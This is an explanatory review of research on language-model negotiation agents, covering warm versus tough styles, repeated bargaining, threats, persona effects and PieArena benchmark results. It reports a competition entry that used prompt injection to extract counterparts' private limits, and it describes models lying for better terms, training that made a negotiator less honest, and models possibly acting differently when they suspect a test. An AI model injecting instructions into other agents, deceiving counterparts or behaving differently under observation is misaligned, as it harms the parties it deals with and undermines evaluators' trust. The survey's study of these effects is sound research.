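With reasoning, Grok reached far fewer agreements, but only bad agreements became less common. The share of its games that ended in a sound agreement rose from 36% to 41.5%. For GPT-5.4-Mini, that share rose from 32% to 81.5%.

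There is less evidence on whether newer models still walk away from good deals when the counterpart is rude. If they overpay less but still walk away, high demands would earn less against them, but the case for warmth would still hold. If they stop doing both, negotiating style would matter less overall.

Some agents succeed by exploiting a weakness in the other model that has little to do with bargaining. The MIT entry Inject+Voss used prompt injection, a message that the other model treats as an instruction, to get counterparts to reveal what they were prepared to offer. When they then proposed something worse, it asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its success shows how easily GPT-4o-mini disclosed private information, and that success would disappear against a model that ignored such instructions.

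Designers can also tune an agent to the opponents they expect. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a tournament agent that limits its demands, as a share of the money on the table, to

*min(max(min(theory, 70%), pool, 52%), 80%)*

If bargaining theory gives a proposer 90% and the figure for the tournament's opponents is 76%, the agent may demand up to 76%. It must offer a human at least 37% but another AI agent only 26%, because people often reject lopsided splits even when that costs them money. A demand that wins such a tournament could therefore fail badly against people.

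### One encounter at a time

Vaccaro and colleagues list four limitations of their study. Every negotiation was a single encounter, and both sides were always AI agents. They didn't systematically test tactics specific to AI, such as prompt injection, and they used only some of the available methods for analysing the transcripts.

The first limitation matters most for comparing styles. An agent that insults or deceives its counterpart never has to face it again, so single encounters don't show some of the harm that harshness and deceit do to the agent using them. They may also understate the risk of generous concessions. Qian and colleagues warn that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation, and expect this to matter more in lasting relationships. Over repeated meetings, an agent might therefore benefit from a warm tone but lose by making generous offers.

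Research on people gives mixed support to the idea that warmth in a negotiation improves later results. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents*, negotiators who are satisfied with one negotiation tend to earn more in the next, but satisfaction can also lead to pride that hurts later results.

#### Twenty sales in a row

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate the same sale 20 times. The item cost the seller 43 and was worth 63 to the buyer, and both agents could read the full record of their earlier negotiations. They paired seven prompts with each other, including "cunning", "desperate", "fairness valuing" and "tit for tat", and found that no prompt was best against every opponent.

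In most pairings, the first agent earned about as much in the last five sales as in the first five. Both agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which apparently learned little from its earlier sales. With agents like these, one sale may be a fair guide to a long series, because neither generous nor harsh treatment in earlier sales changes later prices much.

That wouldn't hold for agents that learn. Liu and colleagues also built an agent that uses the record to predict its opponent. Before each move, it drafts five possible messages, simulates the rest of the negotiation after each, and sends the one with the best result. This raised average earnings for both buyers and sellers with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. Simply letting a model think for longer sometimes lowered earnings. An opponent that learns this way could work out that a gentle agent always gives in around the fifth message,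 or that a tough one is bluffing.

#### Trust that carries over

In the voting experiment, Sarker and colleagues had the same five parties play 20 games, each about a new project. One party's secret goal was for every game to fail. In the main setting, two of the four honest parties had instructions to bargain hard by holding out for more than their minimum until the others seemed unlikely to offer more. After each game, every party rated how much it trusted the others and carried only these ratings into the next game.

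By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust rating at least 82% of the time, but the ratings alone never raised the agreement rate significantly. When agents also received explicit advice on how to use the ratings, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points for Grok-4.1-Fast and up to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same advice didn't help when the researchers replaced the ratings with random numbers, so the improvement depended on the information in the ratings.

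Hard bargaining did poorly in these tests. Without trust ratings, the hard bargainers in the main setting voted down 72% to 81% of the proposals that beat their own minimum, depending on the model. More than half the games failed, although every game had a possible deal that all honest parties could have accepted. One agent turned down an offer in round 8 of 15, saying it was "way too early to settle".

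Holding out may also have damaged reputations. When an offer beat their minimum, agents accepted it 9 to 40 percentage points more often if it came from a party they trusted than from one they distrusted. The saboteur usually attracted most of the distrust. But when Gemini agents rated each other on a fixed set of behaviours, such as how often a party cast a deciding vote against a deal, they mostly distrusted honest hard bargainers, who can easily look like they want the talks to fail.

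The gap in acceptance doesn't prove that distrust caused the rejections, because distrusted parties may have made less attractive offers. Neither experiment followed a warm and a cold version of the same agent through repeated meetings, so nobody yet knows whether the benefits of warmth grow over time.

### Threats that cost nothing

In most of these tests, the worst an agent can do to its counterpart is leave. An agent that threatens to leave and then stays loses nothing, because its next counterpart won't know about the bluff. The threat may not be believable either. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* describes an agent designed never to walk out of a bargaining game, because refusing an offer and waiting for the next is never worse than leaving. A counterpart that understood this could ignore any threat to leave.

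A commitment, by contrast, makes a hard line more profitable against a flexible opponent but riskier against another committed one. Suppose the chair buyer's software can't pay more than $60, and the seller can check this. The seller can accept $60 and gain $20 or refuse and gain nothing, so it should accept. The buyer then gains $60, compared with $40 from an even split. But if the seller has committed just as firmly to taking no less than $100, there is no deal.

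An agent without such software can still try to seem committed by holding out. *Conditional Recall* (2025) illustrates this with a rug worth $2,000 to the seller and $12,000 to the buyer. The seller asks $10,000. Suppose the buyer offers $4,000, and each side suspects that the other might never budge. In a model by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, even a flexible negotiator then pretends to be stubborn and waits for the other to give in.

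Giving in leaves either side with a gain of $2,000, while winning brings $8,000. If delay costs a fraction *r* of the gain per day, and the other side gives in with probability *λ* per day, waiting is just worthwhile when

*r × $2,000 = λ × $6,000*

So *λ* is a third of *r*. If delay costs 3% a day, each side has a 1% chance of giving in each day, and the standoff lasts about 50 days on average. When both sides start out equally likely to be stubborn, each can expect a gain worth only about $2,000, so delay destroys more than half of the $10,000 surplus.

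Holding out works only on someone who remembers how long it has gone on. As *Conditional Recall* puts it, "reputation doesn't work on the forgetful". Language models can remember earlier parts of the same conversation, but most tests last a few dozen messages at most and then wipe the agents' memory, so they can't show how much a reputation for stubbornness would earn over several years of contracts.

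Real threats can also make both sides worse off than if they had never met. Suppose a supplier demands an extra $300 and threatens to stop deliveries, which would cost the manufacturer $1,000 and the supplier itself $200. If the supplier always carries out the threat, and the manufacturer gives in with probability *q*, the supplier's expected gain is

*300q − 200(1 − q)*

The threat is profitable only if the manufacturer gives in more than 40% of the time. A test that scores every impasse as zero leaves out both the $200 and the $1,000. It could therefore understate what a credible threat earns, because the target has too little to fear, and what a failed threat costs. The scripts in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* mark threats as credible, but nobody in them has real money at stake.

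### Acting a part

A model may earn more or less by playing a warm or tough character for one conversation than it would if training had made it lastingly warm or tough.

A model may overact its assigned style. The angry buyers who got steep discounts and then refused them behaved more like a caricature of anger than a tough purchasing manager, which makes hard-line styles look worse than they would if played realistically. A model may also slip out of character, as some "hardliner" truckers did when they failed to walk away. That makes styles look more alike than they are.

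In *Personality engineering with AI agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan accept that warm or dominant behaviour in an AI agent needn't reflect a stable disposition like a person's. They also warn that moving from 60 to 70 on a warmth scale may not change behaviour as much as moving from 70 to 80, and that the same prompt may work differently in another model. They suggest checking an agent's style with personality questionnaires, human ratings and analysis of its messages.

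Training can produce a negotiating style that nobody requested. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training a model for higher bargaining payoffs made it a stronger but less honest negotiator. When buyers and sellers trained together, they ended up bargaining aggressively, and sellers did better but total gains fell. The experiment used one base model with its reasoning switched off, and the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they could not lose future customers by being deceitful. Training in a market with repeat business could well produce a gentler agent.

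Whether an agent's negotiating style comes from its prompt or its training matters to a principal who wants to change it. The principal can easily rewrite a prompt, but a trained habit may persist despite an instruction to be honest or kind. Few studies have compared prompted and trained versions of the same style in the same negotiations.

### The same model on both sides

Every agent in the MIT competition ran on GPT-4o-mini. The competition overstates the general value of warmth if that model reacts more negatively to rudeness than other models do, and understates it if the model reacts less negatively.

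Models from the same family may also agree more easily. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found higher agreement rates in such pairings. When most negotiations already end in a deal, a warm agent has less room to improve the deal rate, so tests within one family could understate the risk that a cold agent fails to reach deals with models from other families.

PieArena, the benchmark based on MBA exercises, includes a clear example of how little can be learned from a model's results against itself. Zhu and colleagues had each model play both sides of a case about hiring a consultant. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 created 80.0% of the largest possible pie, significantly less than the 87.4% for pairs of MBA students. But against other models, in cases with several issues, Opus took an average of 58.9% of the pie, the largest share of any model. These figures don't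 conflict, because they measure different skills in different cases, though someone who saw only the first would probably have expected Opus to do badly.

Testing against a mix of models helps, because a negotiating style that does well against several unrelated models is less likely to depend on the behavior of one. Using a counterpart that follows known rules, as Zhang and colleagues do, also helps.

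### Models that may recognise a test

A negotiation over a chair, with round-number outside options of $40 and $120, looks like a classroom exercise, and a capable model may well recognise it as one. It might then behave better than usual because the setting suggests it is being watched, or lie and bully more freely because the setting suggests nobody can get hurt. The first would make hard-line agents look milder than they would be in real use, and the second would make them look harsher.

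Negotiation experiments that test either possibility are hard to find. Researchers could give the same model the same numbers twice, once as an obvious exercise and once inside what looks like a firm's ordinary purchasing system, and compare its offers and honesty. They would also have to ask the model afterwards whether it had suspected a test, though its answer might not be reliable.

### GPT-5 against MBA students

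Zhu and colleagues collected 167 negotiations involving students at the end of an MBA negotiation course at an elite American university. In 144 of them, the student faced GPT-5.

In one exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5, with price as the only issue. Among 68 completed deals, balanced for who spoke first, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. Some students faced GPT-5 alone, and others faced a version with extra software that privately tracked both sides' priorities and planned each message. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students in both setups.

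The other exercise was a job offer with seven issues, and students had coaching on that kind of negotiation just beforehand. They took 53.8% of the pie against GPT-5 with the extra software, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Both results cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, but about 92% did in each exercise.

These exercises compare a model with people and don't test a warm GPT-5 against a cold one, but they show that the better language models of 2025 were no longer easy opponents. GPT-5 is well behind the newest models, so an agent that depends on its counterpart's mistakes will probably find fewer of them.

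#### Lies, instructions and reputation

PieArena also has 13 models negotiate with each other. A language model judged how often each agent lied and rated its reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the results without the extra software:

| Model | Share of the pie | Deal rate | Lie rate | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 96.1% | 22.6% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7% | 95.8% | 39.9% | 0.64 |
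| Grok 4 | 52.1% | 92.8% | 11.3% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.2% | 94.4% | 33.9% | 0.64 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 44.9% | 92.1% | 5.8% | 0.56 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 40.3% | 78.9% | 22.6% | 0.57 |

GPT-5 took the largest share and had one of the best reputations, so a strong bargainer doesn't have to be unpleasant. Grok 3 Mini lied least but had the worst reputation, which suggests the judge was rating much more than honesty.

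In the multi-issue negotiations, agents that lied more got slightly better terms. Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 deals, controlling for which models were playing. They estimated that an agent whose lie rate was 30 percentage points above its counterpart's took about 1 percentage point more of the pie, and an agent whose reputation was 0.1 lower took about 2.3 points more. Lying may have helped a little, but the lower reputations could be a result of the larger shares, since a judge may think less of an agent that took more.

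A bad reputation has no consequences in a single encounter, so these figures probably overstate the benefits of deceit. Price-only tests may overstate them further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied 23% of the time in cases with several issues but 50% of the time when only price was at stake. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price haggling relies on claims about costs and rival quotes that the other side can't check.

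Most models followed their instructions well. In the price-only case, all 13 respected their outside option at least 99% of the time, so a seller facing one of them would be unlikely to get $126 for the chair. The clearest failures were in formatting. Only 68% of Claude Opus 4.5's final outputs had the required form, and the rest often had comments added after otherwise correct terms. A firm whose software reads those outputs could lose a deal over formatting alone.

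### What the tests measure well

These experiments are very good at measuring how particular models respond to particular styles when the researchers know every payoff. Researchers can change one line of a prompt and rerun the same negotiation. An agent that has just faced a bully starts the next negotiation unaffected, as a person rarely does. Researchers can also test combinations that people find hard to keep up, such as being very warm and very dominant at once.

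They can do this on a scale that no study of people can match. If researchers split 167 chair sales, as many as PieArena's negotiations with students, between warm and cold sellers, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about $13 between the two styles. With 38,612 sales, as many as the MIT competition ran, they would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 90 cents.
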